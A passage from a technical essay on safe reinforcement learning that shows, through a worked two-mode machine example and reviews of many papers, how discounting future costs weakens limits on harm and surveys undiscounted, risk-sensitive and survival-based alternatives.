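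These tasks suit the method because most runs have some cost, such as battery use, and Tangri and Calliess say that the method's stability depends on this. In the two-mode machine, the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A batch without a failure therefore gives an estimated mean and variance of zero, so the Cantelli limit appears to be met however dangerous the policy is.

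## How discounting weakens a limit on harm

In the two-mode machine, fast mode has the higher expected return only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.991. At γ = 0.999, the expected return is 500 in fast mode and 900 in careful mode. At any γ, a fast step earns 0.1 more than a careful one and has a 0.001 chance of catastrophe, but the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, that future is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, so a fast step gains 0.1 and loses 0.089 on average. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 899, so the average loss is 0.9, nine times the gain.

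Raising γ can therefore make an agent careful without any penalty or limit. But the γ required depends on the chance of catastrophe per fast step, q, as the size of a penalty does. Careful mode is better when the effective horizon exceeds about 1/(9q) steps, which is about 110 steps for q = 0.001 and about 11,000 for q = 0.00001. A longer horizon also protects only the agent's own future reward. Injuring a bystander still doesn't reduce that reward unless the designer adds a penalty for the injury, which then needs its own discount factor.

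### A failure probability with a random deadline

Researchers usually discount costs as well as rewards. In 2026 papers, Rao and colleagues define the constrained problem with a single discount factor, γ, below 1 for both, while Tangri and Calliess give cost its own factor, γ_c, also below 1.

Suppose the cost is 1 at the step where the machine fails and 0 at every other step, and the owner limits the expected discounted cost to 0.1. If the machine always runs fast, its expected discounted cost is 0.001/(1 − 0.999γ_c).

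| Cost discount factor γ_c | Discounted cost of fast mode | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | yes |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | no |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | no |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The machine behaves identically in every row and is certain to fail eventually. At γ_c = 0.99, an owner who takes the limit to mean "at most a 10% chance of failure" would approve it.

The 0.091 is still a probability, but of a different event. Imagine that after every step somebody switches the machine off with probability 1 − γ_c, whatever it has been doing. The chance that no switch-off comes before step t is γ_c^t, which is exactly the weight that discounting gives to a failure at step t. If T is the step at which the machine fails, then

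E[γ_c^T] = P(the machine fails before the random switch-off).

At γ_c = 0.99, a fast step ends in failure with probability 0.001 and in a switch-off with probability 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. Failures therefore account for 0.001/0.01099, or 9.1%, of all endings.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses this identity to turn a limit on the probability of failure into a limit on expected cost. It describes the discounted version as a weighted average of the chances of staying safe over all horizons, where a horizon of h steps has weight (1 − γ)γ^h. At γ = 0.99, horizons shorter than 69 steps have half the total weight.

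The identity holds only if each run incurs the cost at most once. Wagener and colleagues ensure this by splitting failure into an entry state with a cost of 1 and a permanent state with no cost. If the failed machine incurred a cost of 1 at every step, its discounted cost would be 9.1, which is too large to be a probability.

In their training method, a backup policy takes over whenever the agent proposes an action that is too risky compared with the backup's own choice. They prove that the final policy's discounted failure probability exceeds the backup's by at most a small error. This result is strong because it needs almost no assumptions about the environment, but discounting gives later failures less weight. At γ = 0.99, a backup policy with a discounted failure probability of 9.1% could still be certain to fail eventually.

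### Harm that arrives late

At a discount factor of γ_c = 0.99, harm that is 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004. Suppose a factory robot can either neutralise a chemical, causing an immediate harm of 0.01, or store it in a drum that is certain to leak after 1,000 steps, causing a harm of 100. The discounted harm from the leak is about 0.004, which is less than 0.01, so an agent that minimises discounted harm will store the chemical.

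A catastrophe can also stay within the limit if it happens late enough. A machine that is safe for 230 steps, or 23 seconds at a tenth of a second per step, and then certain to fail has a discounted cost of 0.099, which is within the limit of 0.1.

A discounted limit still restricts early failures. Any failure within the first H steps has a weight of at least γ_c^(H−1), so a limit of d keeps the probability of failing in those steps at or below d/γ_c^(H−1). With d = 0.1 and γ_c = 0.99, this bound is 11% for the first 10 steps and 27% for the first 100. For periods longer than 230 steps, it exceeds 100%, so the limit allows even certain failure within the period.

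*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar estimate for its own constraint, which counts unsafe steps over a run of fixed length T. If training discounts those steps, the chance of a violation can exceed the intended δ by an amount on the order of δT(1 − γ). For a fixed T, this excess shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. But with 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, it is about ten times δ, so the estimate is of little use in that case. The paper also gives a stricter allowance per step that removes the excess, but here it is about 2,300 times smaller than the undiscounted allowance, and there are less drastic remedies.

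Agents trained with discounting have neglected distant consequences in experiments. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, trained simulated robots on tasks of up to 2,000 steps. In one task, the robot had to visit 15 zones, each with its own deadline, and the run ended as soon as it missed one. They compared an agent trained at γ = 0.99 with a method designed to maximise the undiscounted total reward. The discounted agent achieved a higher discounted return but a lower undiscounted total, so it was better at its own objective, but that objective did not match the intended one. The same pattern appeared, less strongly, in a version without deadlines. These tasks measured reward, but discounting reduces the weight of later costs in the same way.

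Li and colleagues also show why practitioners keep discounting. A standard algorithm trained without it had worse final performance on all three of their tasks, even when performance was measured without discounting. The total reward of a long run is hard to estimate because it varies a great deal by chance, and discounting reduces this variation by giving less weight to distant rewards. So a designer may choose a discount factor of 0.99 because it improves training, and never consider how it affects a safety limit.

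Discounting can also make an estimate of safety too cautious if it applies to success instead of failure. Yun and colleagues define a discounted value for reaching a safe region without an accident on the way. By the same argument as before, this value equals the probability of arriving safely before a random stop, which is never higher than the probability of arriving safely at all. An agent that relies on this value will underestimate its safety, which is the opposite of the error caused by discounting failures.

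### Risks first, duties last

Suppose the designer leaves cost undiscounted and caps the chance of ever failing at 10%, but still discounts reward at γ = 0.99. The limit now applies to the whole run, though discounting reward still favours taking risks as early as possible.

Every fast step adds the same 0.1% risk, but its net benefit shrinks by 1% with each step of delay, from 0.1 − 0.0891 = 0.0109 at the first step to 0.004 after 100 steps. The best plan is therefore to take the 105 fast steps first and then run carefully, which is worth 90.68. A machine that ran carefully for 1,000 steps before taking its 105 fast ones would have almost the same total risk, but would gain only 0.00003 over the 90 from careful mode alone.

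Few owners would choose this order. When a machine is new, they have had the least time to find out whether the estimated risk is right, and a failure would lose them the most working life.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) reports that designers often set a higher discount factor for cost than for reward because they consider safety more important. It also notes that when the two factors differ, there may be no optimal policy among those that depend only on the current state. For example, if the machine has any fixed chance of running fast at each step, however small, it is certain to fail eventually. The only policy of this kind within the 10% limit is therefore to always be careful, which is worth 90. The machine has to count its steps to earn 90.68, but most work on constrained problems considers only policies that depend on the current state alone.

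If cost has the lower discount factor, the incentive is reversed. With γ = 0.99 for reward, γ_c = 0.98 for cost and a limit of 0.02, the machine can run carefully for 43 steps and then run fast forever. It is certain to fail eventually, but its discounted cost is just under 0.02 and its return is 90.64.

A discounting agent prefers to put off costly duties, just as it prefers to receive rewards early. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must get from one state to another with probability one. Waiting is free, and moving costs 1. Moving later always lowers the discounted cost, but the agent must eventually move, so no optimal policy exists. The move could represent any necessary but expensive job without a deadline, such as dismantling a disused plant.

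Suppose the agent moves with probability p at each step. For any p above zero it is certain to move eventually, so it meets the requirement. Its expected discounted cost is

J = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

| Chance of moving at each step | Average wait in steps | Discounted cost at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.09 |

The cost falls towards zero as p does. At p = 0 it would be exactly zero, but then the agent never moves and breaks the requirement. So for every acceptable policy there is a better one that waits longer. (The formula is the one for the discounted cost of fast mode, with p in place of the chance of catastrophe.)

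Savas and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies always exist. This is useful for computation, but a near-optimal policy can still delay dismantling the plant for a long time. To get within 0.01 of the unattainable minimum, the agent must move with a probability of about 0.0001 per step, so it waits 9,900 steps on average.

Savas and colleagues attribute the waiting to combining a discounted objective with an undiscounted requirement. The requirement has no deadline, so the agent can satisfy it at any time, and the discounted objective favours doing so later. Penalising the wait solves this only when γ is high enough. If waiting carries a penalty of 0.1 per step, then waiting forever has a discounted penalty of 0.1/(1 − γ), while moving at once still has a penalty of 1. The agent therefore keeps waiting whenever γ is below 0.9, but moves immediately at γ = 0.99.

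Without such a requirement, the agent may never complete its task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a line of positions from 0 to 5, with its goal at 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, and at position 0 the robot can push against the end of the line and stay there. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and nothing after that. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. But at γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and 11.4 for walking, so the optimal policy is to stay at 0 forever.

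In this example, any γ above about 0.92 makes the robot walk. Georgiev and colleagues prove more generally that if a robot can reach its goal but can also go round in a circle, then for some costs and some discount factor the optimal discounted policy never reaches the goal. Their proof doesn't show how often this happens at the discount factors engineers use, but they argue that an engineer who picks a γ close to 1 can only hope it is close enough. That seems fair for a new task, since the threshold depends on costs and distances the engineer may not know beforehand.

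### An allowance that earns interest

A limit on the total cost of every single run might seem immune to these problems, because it does not average over runs. But discounting weakens it too. As an agent uses up its allowance, what remains has to be restated at each step in terms of current harm. Wachi and colleagues give the rule, which they take partly from the work on Sauté RL. If η_h is the allowance at step h and c_h is the harm done there, then

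η_(h+1) = (η_h − c_h) / γ_c.

With γ_c = 1, this is subtraction. With γ_c = 0.99, any unused allowance also grows by about 1% per step. An untouched allowance of 3 becomes 8.2 after 100 steps and about 70,000 after 1,000.

An agent can also cause a small amount of harm at every step without using up its allowance. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent starts with an allowance of 3, it can cause harm of 0.03 at every step and the allowance stays at 3, because (3 − 0.03)/0.99 = 3. The agent can continue forever, so a limit of 3 on discounted harm permits unlimited total harm.

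For the two-mode machine, an undiscounted limit of 0.1 on the cost of every run rules out fast mode, because a failure costs 1. Under a discounted limit with γ_c = 0.99, a failure after 230 careful steps has a discounted cost below 0.1, so the machine may run fast from then on. If it does, it is certain to fail eventually, even though it meets the limit in every run.

There is no obvious reason why a robot that has injured nobody for 100 steps should then be allowed to injure people more severely. This growth in the allowance would make sense if the allowance were money, which the owner could invest and later spend on repairing damage.

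### Risk aversion that fades

The entropic risk measure, with its risk-aversion parameter b, loses its caution over time if the agent discounts. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove that for a payoff X that arrives t steps from now,

Ent_b(γ^t X) = γ^t × Ent_{bγ^t}(X).

The proof only requires writing out the definition and moving γ^t from the payoff to the parameter. The factor in front scales every option equally, so it does not affect the choice, but the new parameter, bγ^t, does, because it shrinks as the delay grows. Discounting makes the stakes of a distant gamble small, and an agent of this kind is nearly indifferent to risk when the stakes are small.

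In the earlier choice between a sure 95 and the gamble with a rare loss of 1,000, an agent accepts the gamble only when b is below about 0.0023. An agent with b = 0.01 therefore refuses it if the outcome is immediate. But at γ = 0.99, the same agent accepts the gamble if the outcomes of both options are at least 147 steps away, because bγ^t is then below 0.0023.

If the agent evaluates the choice afresh when the time comes, with b back at 0.01, it will refuse. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) contains a similar example, in which a decision maker's preference between two options reverses merely because a year has passed. Hau and colleagues avoid the reversal by having the agent keep to the original schedule, using the level bγ^t at step t:

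V_t(s) = max over actions of { Ent_{bγ^t}[ r(s, a) + γV_{t+1}(s′) ] }.

The resulting plan is consistent and maximises the entropic measure of the whole discounted return. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same recursion, written for costs instead of rewards. But the best action in a given state depends on the time step, even when the horizon is infinite, and the agent becomes less risk-averse over time.

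In the two-mode machine, an agent with b = 0.01 runs carefully for about 140 steps. By then its risk aversion has fallen so far that the extra 0.1 per step outweighs the danger, and the agent runs fast from then on. Risk aversion delays the catastrophe but doesn't make it any less certain. Doubling b adds only 69 careful steps.

Conditional value at risk does not fade in this way, because if every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so does the measure. But it still gives little weight to a late loss when applied to a discounted return.

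### When the run may really end

A reasonable defence of discounting is that the future may not happen. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) describe this possibility as a hazard, the chance at each step that the run ends. They show that every policy has the same value under discounting by γ with no hazard as it has under a hazard of 1 − γ per step with no discounting. On this view, the run really can end at random, and the agent is right to give less weight to harm that it will probably not be around to cause.

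This defence holds for some machines. If the owner of the two-mode machine scraps it with probability 0.01 after every step, whatever its condition, then 9.1% is the true probability that it fails in use, and a limit of 10% correctly permits fast mode. If the owner instead keeps the machine for exactly 1,000 steps, the true probability is 63%. A designer who relies on the defence therefore has to measure how long runs last and set γ_c to match, because a value chosen to make training stable would be right only by coincidence.

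The hazard also has to be known. Fedus and colleagues, following work by the biologist Peter Sozou, show that an agent unsure of the hazard should not discount by a constant factor. If the hazard has an exponential distribution with mean k, the correct weight for an event t steps away is 1/(1 + kt), which is called hyperbolic discounting. With a mean hazard of 0.01, an event 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.00004 if the hazard is known to be 0.01. The weight is larger because the hazard may be very low, in which case the run lasts a long time. For the machine in fast mode, this uncertainty raises the probability of failing before the switch-off from 9.1% to about 20%, which exceeds the limit.

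In a simple test task, an agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, and the hazard, which the agent cannot observe, differs from run to run. Estimating the paths' values with hyperbolic discounting gave a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor tried. With γ = 0.975, the agent picked the right path but misjudged the value of the others, and it would have chosen badly if the best path had been closed. Hyperbolic discounting had a smaller advantage when the agent's assumptions about the hazard were wrong.

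The defence also fails for risk-averse objectives. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) show this in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, using a process that loses 0.2 at every step. Discounted at 0.9, it loses exactly 2 in every run, so its entropic risk measure is −2 at every level of risk aversion b. If the process is instead undiscounted but has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the average loss is still 2, but about one run in eight loses more than 4. The entropic risk measure is then −3.7 at b = 0.4 and minus infinity once b exceeds about 0.53.

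Risk aversion fades with delay because discounting shrinks a distant payoff without making it less likely to arrive, whereas a real hazard makes the full payoff less likely to arrive. A real hazard before the payoff affects the gamble and the sure 95 equally, so an agent that refuses the gamble today would refuse it at any delay.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines what seven axioms about rational preference imply for discounting. They imply some discounting in the long run, but the discount factor γ may vary with the state and action and may even exceed 1 for a while. The axioms are open to dispute, but even if they hold, they do not show that rationality requires a constant γ such as 0.99. The paper gives the example of a walker on one of three parallel paths along a cliff, who can jump down to a lower path but never climb back up. It assigns values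 to the paths and to several routes between them that satisfy all the axioms, but no model with one state per path and a constant γ can reproduce those values. When such a model is fitted to the values of the high path and the routes down from it, the middle path gets a higher value than the low one, the opposite of the assigned order.

Even if the hazard of the run ending is real, known and constant, it justifies discounting later harm only if the harm would end with the run. The drum keeps leaking after the factory robot is scrapped, so a designer who discounts the leak by the robot's chance of still being in service is wrongly assuming that the leak stops when the robot does. Whether later harm to other people should count for less is a separate moral question.

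## Objectives that do not discount harm away

The direct remedy is to stop discounting harm by setting γ_c to 1, and perhaps to stop discounting reward as well. Engineers seldom do this, because discounting makes training work better.

### Why engineers keep discounting

Most algorithms learn by repeated Bellman updates. Each update replaces the estimated value of a state with the reward for the best action plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 10 before an update, they differ by at most 10γ afterwards. At γ = 0.99, any initial error therefore at least halves every 69 updates, and the estimates converge to the same values from any starting guess. This guarantee disappears at γ = 1. For example, if a robot can only drive in circles for no reward, its value V must satisfy V = 0.99V at γ = 0.99, so V is zero. At γ = 1 the equation becomes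 V = V, which is true for any number.

The other difficulty is the noise in undiscounted returns, which Li and colleagues blamed for poor training. They modified the algorithm they had used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so that its value network predicts the spread of the return as well as its mean and makes smaller corrections where the spread is large. With this change, undiscounted PPO matched or beat discounted PPO on all three of their long tasks, and it was clearly better on the task with deadlines. Undiscounted training is therefore possible, at least on simulated tasks of up to 2,000 steps, but it generally needs more data.

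Training on discounted reward can also produce a policy with a very low undiscounted total. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and an exit. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second, the agent can leave for a reward of −1 or go back for a reward of γ. At γ = 0.99, each round trip lowers the total by 0.01, so the total falls without limit if the agent never leaves, but is −2 if it leaves immediately. The discounted return is still higher for circling forever (−1) than for leaving immediately (−1.99).

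Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ can fail to close the gap when a task contains cycles. Their example is weak evidence because its reward contains γ, so changing γ also changes the reward. If we fix the reward for going back at 0.99 and raise γ to 0.999, circling is worth −5.5 and leaving is worth −2.0, so the agent leaves.

They also prove a bound on how much total return a trained agent can lose. With perfect training, the bound shrinks to a term proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest run, so it is infinite if a run can go on forever. One of their remedies is to assign a value to the end of a run. In the example, any value above 1.01 makes leaving optimal at γ = 0.99. In a safety problem, the designer would have to withhold this value from runs that end in catastrophe, or the agent would have a reason to cause one.

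### A tighter limit

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the discount factor and works out how much the limit must shrink to compensate. Let a run have N steps, and let U_t be 1 if the agent is in an unsafe state at step t and 0 otherwise. The designer wants at most a probability δ of any violation, and therefore allows δ/N per step. With discounting, the constraint is

E[U₀ + γU₁ + … + γ^(N−1) U_(N−1)] ≤ (δ/N) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1)).

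The smallest weight on the left is γ^(N−1), for the last step. Dividing both sides by it gives an upper bound on the undiscounted expected number of violations, which is in turn at least the probability of having any. So

P(any violation) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1 − γ^N) / (N(1 − γ)γ^(N−1)).

The paper's shorter estimate of the excess, δT(1 − γ) with T = N − 1, leaves out a factor of 1/γ^T, so it is reliable only when γ is very close to 1.

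| γ, for runs of 1,000 steps | κ | Guaranteed bound when δ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,293 | none |
| 0.999 | 1.72 | 17.2% |
| 0.9999 | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

The two-mode machine shows that the first row is not just an artefact of the proof. At γ = 0.99, the machine can run carefully for 220 steps and fast for the remaining 780. If only the step on which it fails counts as a violation, this policy meets the discounted constraint but has a 54% chance of failing.

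Dividing the allowance by κ gives the exact correction. The right-hand side becomes δγ^(N−1), which treats every violation as if it came at the last step, so the probability of a violation is again at most δ. Paternain and colleagues had derived the same limit for tasks without a fixed end, where it guarantees safety only up to a time T that the designer chooses. To ensure that some policy can meet the limit, they assume there is a policy whose probability of ever being unsafe is at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ. For T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and δ = 10%, this bound is about four in a hundred million.

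The correction is tolerable at γ = 0.999, where it cuts the allowance by a factor of 1.72, but severe at γ = 0.99. There, the machine is not allowed any fast steps in about the first 540 steps, although it can take about 70 at the very end, when discounting has made their rewards nearly worthless.

The robot experiments used γ = 0.99 and the uncorrected allowance. The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly to changing targets among obstacles. While walking, for example, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within the area spanned by its feet. The algorithm first computes an ordinary PPO update. If that update would violate a condition on the estimated cost, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest update that does not.

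In simulation, the humanoid broke its limits far less often than one trained by plain PPO, and in the walking task it eventually earned a comparable reward. In the squatting task, the method was safer than both constrained policy optimisation and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty differed from task to task. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training.

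The theorem does not explain these results, because its bounds on the chance of a violation exceed 100%. The bound is about 300% for the humanoid, with 500-step episodes and δ = 10%, and over 11,000% for the drone, with 1,000-step episodes and δ = 5%. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved, and that the experiments did not meet some of its assumptions. The experiments used a discount factor below 1 because training worked better that way.

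### Total reward when every run ends

Su and colleagues drop the discount factor and maximise Ent_b(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …), the entropic risk measure of the plain sum of rewards. They assume every run eventually ends under any fixed policy. The optimal values, if finite, then satisfy the undiscounted entropic recursion, with V = 0 once the run is over. The risk-aversion parameter b is the same at every step, so the agent does not become less cautious later in the run. They also prove that some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. Substituting w = −e^(−bV) makes the equation linear for any fixed policy, so linear programming can solve the problem.

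The same holds for entropic value at risk, but not for conditional value at risk. The algorithm handles entropic value at risk by solving the problem for a list of values of b and choosing the best result.

Su and colleagues tested the method on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops after going broke or reaching 7 units. The reward is the final capital, or −1 for going broke. When the objective focused on the worst 20% of outcomes, the best policy was to quit at once. At 40%, it was to bet one unit at a time and quit with one unit left. At 70% and 90%, the gambler always ended up broke or with 7 units. Each policy is a short table that lists the bet for each amount of capital, so a person can check it.

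The two-mode machine violates the assumption, because in careful mode it never stops. Suppose instead that the owner scraps it with probability 0.01 after every step. With b close to zero, the expected totals are 90.99 for fast mode and 90 for careful mode, as they were with discounting. Raising b does not help, because fast mode is better at every level of risk aversion. A machine that could be scrapped after any step is more certain of a decent total if it earns quickly. The entropic measure only accounts for losses that appear in the reward. If a catastrophe also carries a penalty of 5, an agent with b = 0.05 chooses careful mode and never switches. A risk-neutral agent would need a penalty more than twice as large to choose careful mode.

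The designer has to keep b small enough for the values to be finite, because this criterion ranks all policies worth minus infinity equally.

### Average reward per step

For a machine that is meant to run indefinitely, the natural undiscounted objective is the long-run average:

lim (1/N) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1)] as N grows.

Careful mode averages 0.9 per step. Fast mode averages zero, because the machine is certain to fail eventually and earns nothing after that. Careful mode is therefore better for every q above zero, without any penalty to tune.

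This result depends on the catastrophe being permanent. An event that happens once and leaves later rewards unchanged does not affect the long-run average. If a robot injures a bystander, incurs a penalty of a million and carries on working, the penalty contributes a million divided by N to the average over N steps, and this contribution shrinks to zero as N grows. A finite delay does not change the average either, so dismantling the disused plant today or in a million steps gives the same result, even if every step of waiting carries a penalty.

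The opposite holds for permanent losses, where no one-off gain, however large, can justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping for good. If careful mode also fails with probability one in a million per step, both modes average zero, and the criterion ranks a machine that lasts a thousand steps equally with one that lasts a million.

A limit on average cost has the same blind spot. If a failure costs 1 at the step where it happens, its long-run average is zero, so always running fast satisfies any limit. The designer has to charge 1 for every step spent in the failed state instead. The average cost is then exactly the probability of ever failing. (For a limit on total cost the advice is the reverse, since there only the first failed step should count.)

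Yin and colleagues cite an early numerical comparison by Mahadevan and others in which discounting produced better policies than maximising average reward. Average reward seems best suited to steady work such as routing traffic, where events recur and, unlike most catastrophes, no single one matters much.

### Violations that shorten the horizon

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep a discount factor but make it depend on the agent's behaviour. Each action in each state has a continuation probability α, which is 1 if the action violates nothing and lower if it does. The agent learns with αr in place of the reward r and αγ in place of γ, so the value of a policy is

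V(s) = E[α × (r + γV(s′))].

A violation reduces both the present reward and the weight of all later rewards. If the designer sets α to 0.99 for every fast step, the value of fast mode falls from 91 to 47, while careful mode stays at 90.

To see which constraint this represents, treat discounting once more as a random stop, at a step T that equals t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. Separately, the run survives each step with probability α. The chance of surviving through step t is the product α₀α₁…α_t, so the chance of surviving until the random stop is

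P(survival) = (1 − γ) × E[α₀ + γα₀α₁ + γ²α₀α₁α₂ + …].

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this is the value of a policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step. The designer can therefore require survival with probability at least ρ by adding a Lagrange multiplier λ to the reward at every step and training as before. One multiplier is enough, however many kinds of violation α includes. If the reward is already "1 minus effort", the 1 acts as a survival bonus, and the simulated walkers in the experiments needed no multiplier.

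The theory assumes that rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a violation would shrink the agent's future losses, so the agent could benefit from committing one on purpose.

The requirement still gives little weight to late harm. If α is 0 at a catastrophe and 1 everywhere else, the requirement is the same as the discounted limit on failure, and at γ = 0.99 fast mode has a survival probability of 91%.

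Nor does a limit on survival control total harm. A common choice is α = e^(−kc), where c is the cost at that step and k sets how severely violations count. The product of the αs is then e^(−kC), where C is the total cost up to the random moment T, and

P(survival) = E[e^(−kC)].

The expected discounted cost is the average of C. Either this average or the survival probability can differ greatly between policies while the other stays the same. In the earlier pair of policies, one causes harm of 1 in every run and the other causes harm of 1,000 in one run out of a thousand. If k = 1 and all harm happens at the first step, both policies have an average cost of 1, but the first has a survival probability of 37% and the second 99.9%. Raising the rare harm from 1,000 to a million multiplies its average by a thousand and leaves the survival probability at 99.9%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that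 the two measures can diverge even with two states and two actions.

The example also shows that, between policies with the same average harm, the objective tends to favour the one that concentrates it in a few terrible runs. This bias seems more worrying than the missing bound. It arises because e^(−kC) is almost zero once C is large, so extra harm in a run that is already bad barely changes the objective. The entropic risk measure, applied to cost, tends to favour the policy that spreads harm more evenly across runs.

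Survival does determine average cost when C follows an exponential distribution. If the mean of C is τ, the survival probability is 1/(1 + kτ), so a lower limit on survival sets an upper limit on average cost. Milosevic and colleagues propose checking whether C is exponential by plotting how often accumulated cost exceeds each level. On standard benchmarks, the fit was close for some tasks and poor for others. They present the method as suited to signals such as excessive joint torque, where a violation is a sign that the gait is deteriorating, and not as a guarantee against any particular action. That description is fair, but it means most catastrophes fall outside the method's intended use.

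### Values that only need the right sign

Discounting can be harmless when the value is only used to tell whether a state is safe. Yun and colleagues train their backup policy on a safe-arrival value, which is 1 in the safe target region, 0 in a failure state, and β times the value of the next state everywhere else, for a discount factor β below 1. In a deterministic system, a policy that arrives safely after n steps has a value of β^n, and one that never does has a value of 0. At β = 0.99, an arrival 1,000 steps away has a value of about 0.00004, but any positive value still means that the policy arrives safely. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to arrive quickly.

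In a simulated flying robot, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed policy. In practice, a neural network can hardly distinguish 0.00004 from zero, but the safety guarantee does not depend on the learned value.

The discounted equation of Hsu and colleagues behaves differently. Their exact equation for reaching a target without failing has the same problem as undiscounted reward: a robot that circles forever without arriving can have almost any value, including one that marks it as successful. They fix this by mixing in the present situation:

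V(s) = (1 − γ) × max{l(s), g(s)} + γ × max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over actions of V(s′) } }.

The functions g and l are the same as before, and V(s) ≤ 0 still marks success. Hsu and colleagues prove that this version never marks an unsafe state as safe, but it can miss some safe states. The missed region shrinks as γ approaches 1.

The braking car shows how large that region can be. With g and l equal to 1 or −1, a car that can stop after n steps has V = 1 − 2γ^n. At γ = 0.99, V becomes positive at n = 69, so the equation wrongly classifies every car that needs at least that many steps as a failure. At γ = 0.999, the cut-off is 693 steps. Hsu and colleagues therefore raise γ gradually towards 1 during training, which keeps the early updates stable and the final answer nearly exact.

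The proof covers the exact solution, not a network's estimate of it. The rate of false success predictions, where the policy went on to fail, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. For the cars, running the policy forward in an accurate simulator before trusting it removes these errors.

When transitions are random, the sign of the value no longer guarantees safety. Yun's value becomes the average of β^n over all runs, with failed runs counted as zero, so a positive value shows only that arrival is possible. The value's size then matters, but it combines risk with delay. Suppose one route is certain to arrive safely in 100 steps, and another takes 10 steps but ends in a crash half the time. At β = 0.99 the safe route is worth 0.37 and the dangerous one 0.45, so the agent takes the dangerous one. Hsu's equation has a similar problem if the agent averages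 V over possible next states. A 10% chance of an unsafe state with value 1 and a 90% chance of a safe state with value −1 average to −0.8, which would count as safe.

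## When the catastrophe is unknown in advance

Every method described so far assumes that the catastrophe is known in advance. Someone has labelled the failed state or assigned it a cost or penalty, and the agent only has to learn to avoid it. But a cost function covers only the harms its designer foresaw. An agent can discover others by trial and error, but it may have to cause an irreversible harm to discover it.

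Suppose the manual for the two-mode machine covers only careful mode, and nobody knows what fast mode does. An agent that tests fast mode for 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of destroying the machine. If the machine survives, the test rules out only failure rates above about 3% per step, which is thirty times the true rate.

### Regret and the two doors

Theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is the best policy's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and act for T steps. The agent succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per step then shrinks towards zero.

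An agent faces two identical doors. Behind one it will earn 1 per step forever, behind the other it will earn nothing, and once it enters it can never leave. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T when the good door is on the left and pT when it is on the right. These sum to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. No algorithm can guarantee less, because the only way to get evidence is to open a door. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same argument with two mirrored environments, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

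Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid the problem of unknown catastrophes by assuming either that the agent can get from any state to any other or that the environment resets after each run. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. If the agent is trapped where every policy earns nothing, it counts as optimal by this standard.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents guaranteed to become optimal, in this forgiving sense, in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that some neglected sequence of actions leads to something better, so it has to keep trying everything. They prove that any event you can name will then either happen or move permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the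 agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. The result concerns endless runs and gives no time scale, but it is a good reason to stop aiming for agents that become optimal in every environment.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require that a recalled agent can still get home with probability at least δ. This requirement needs no list of harms because it rules out whatever the agent cannot come back from, including things nobody thought of. But the agent has to judge whether it can get back before it knows how the environment works, so it needs a belief about which environments are possible.

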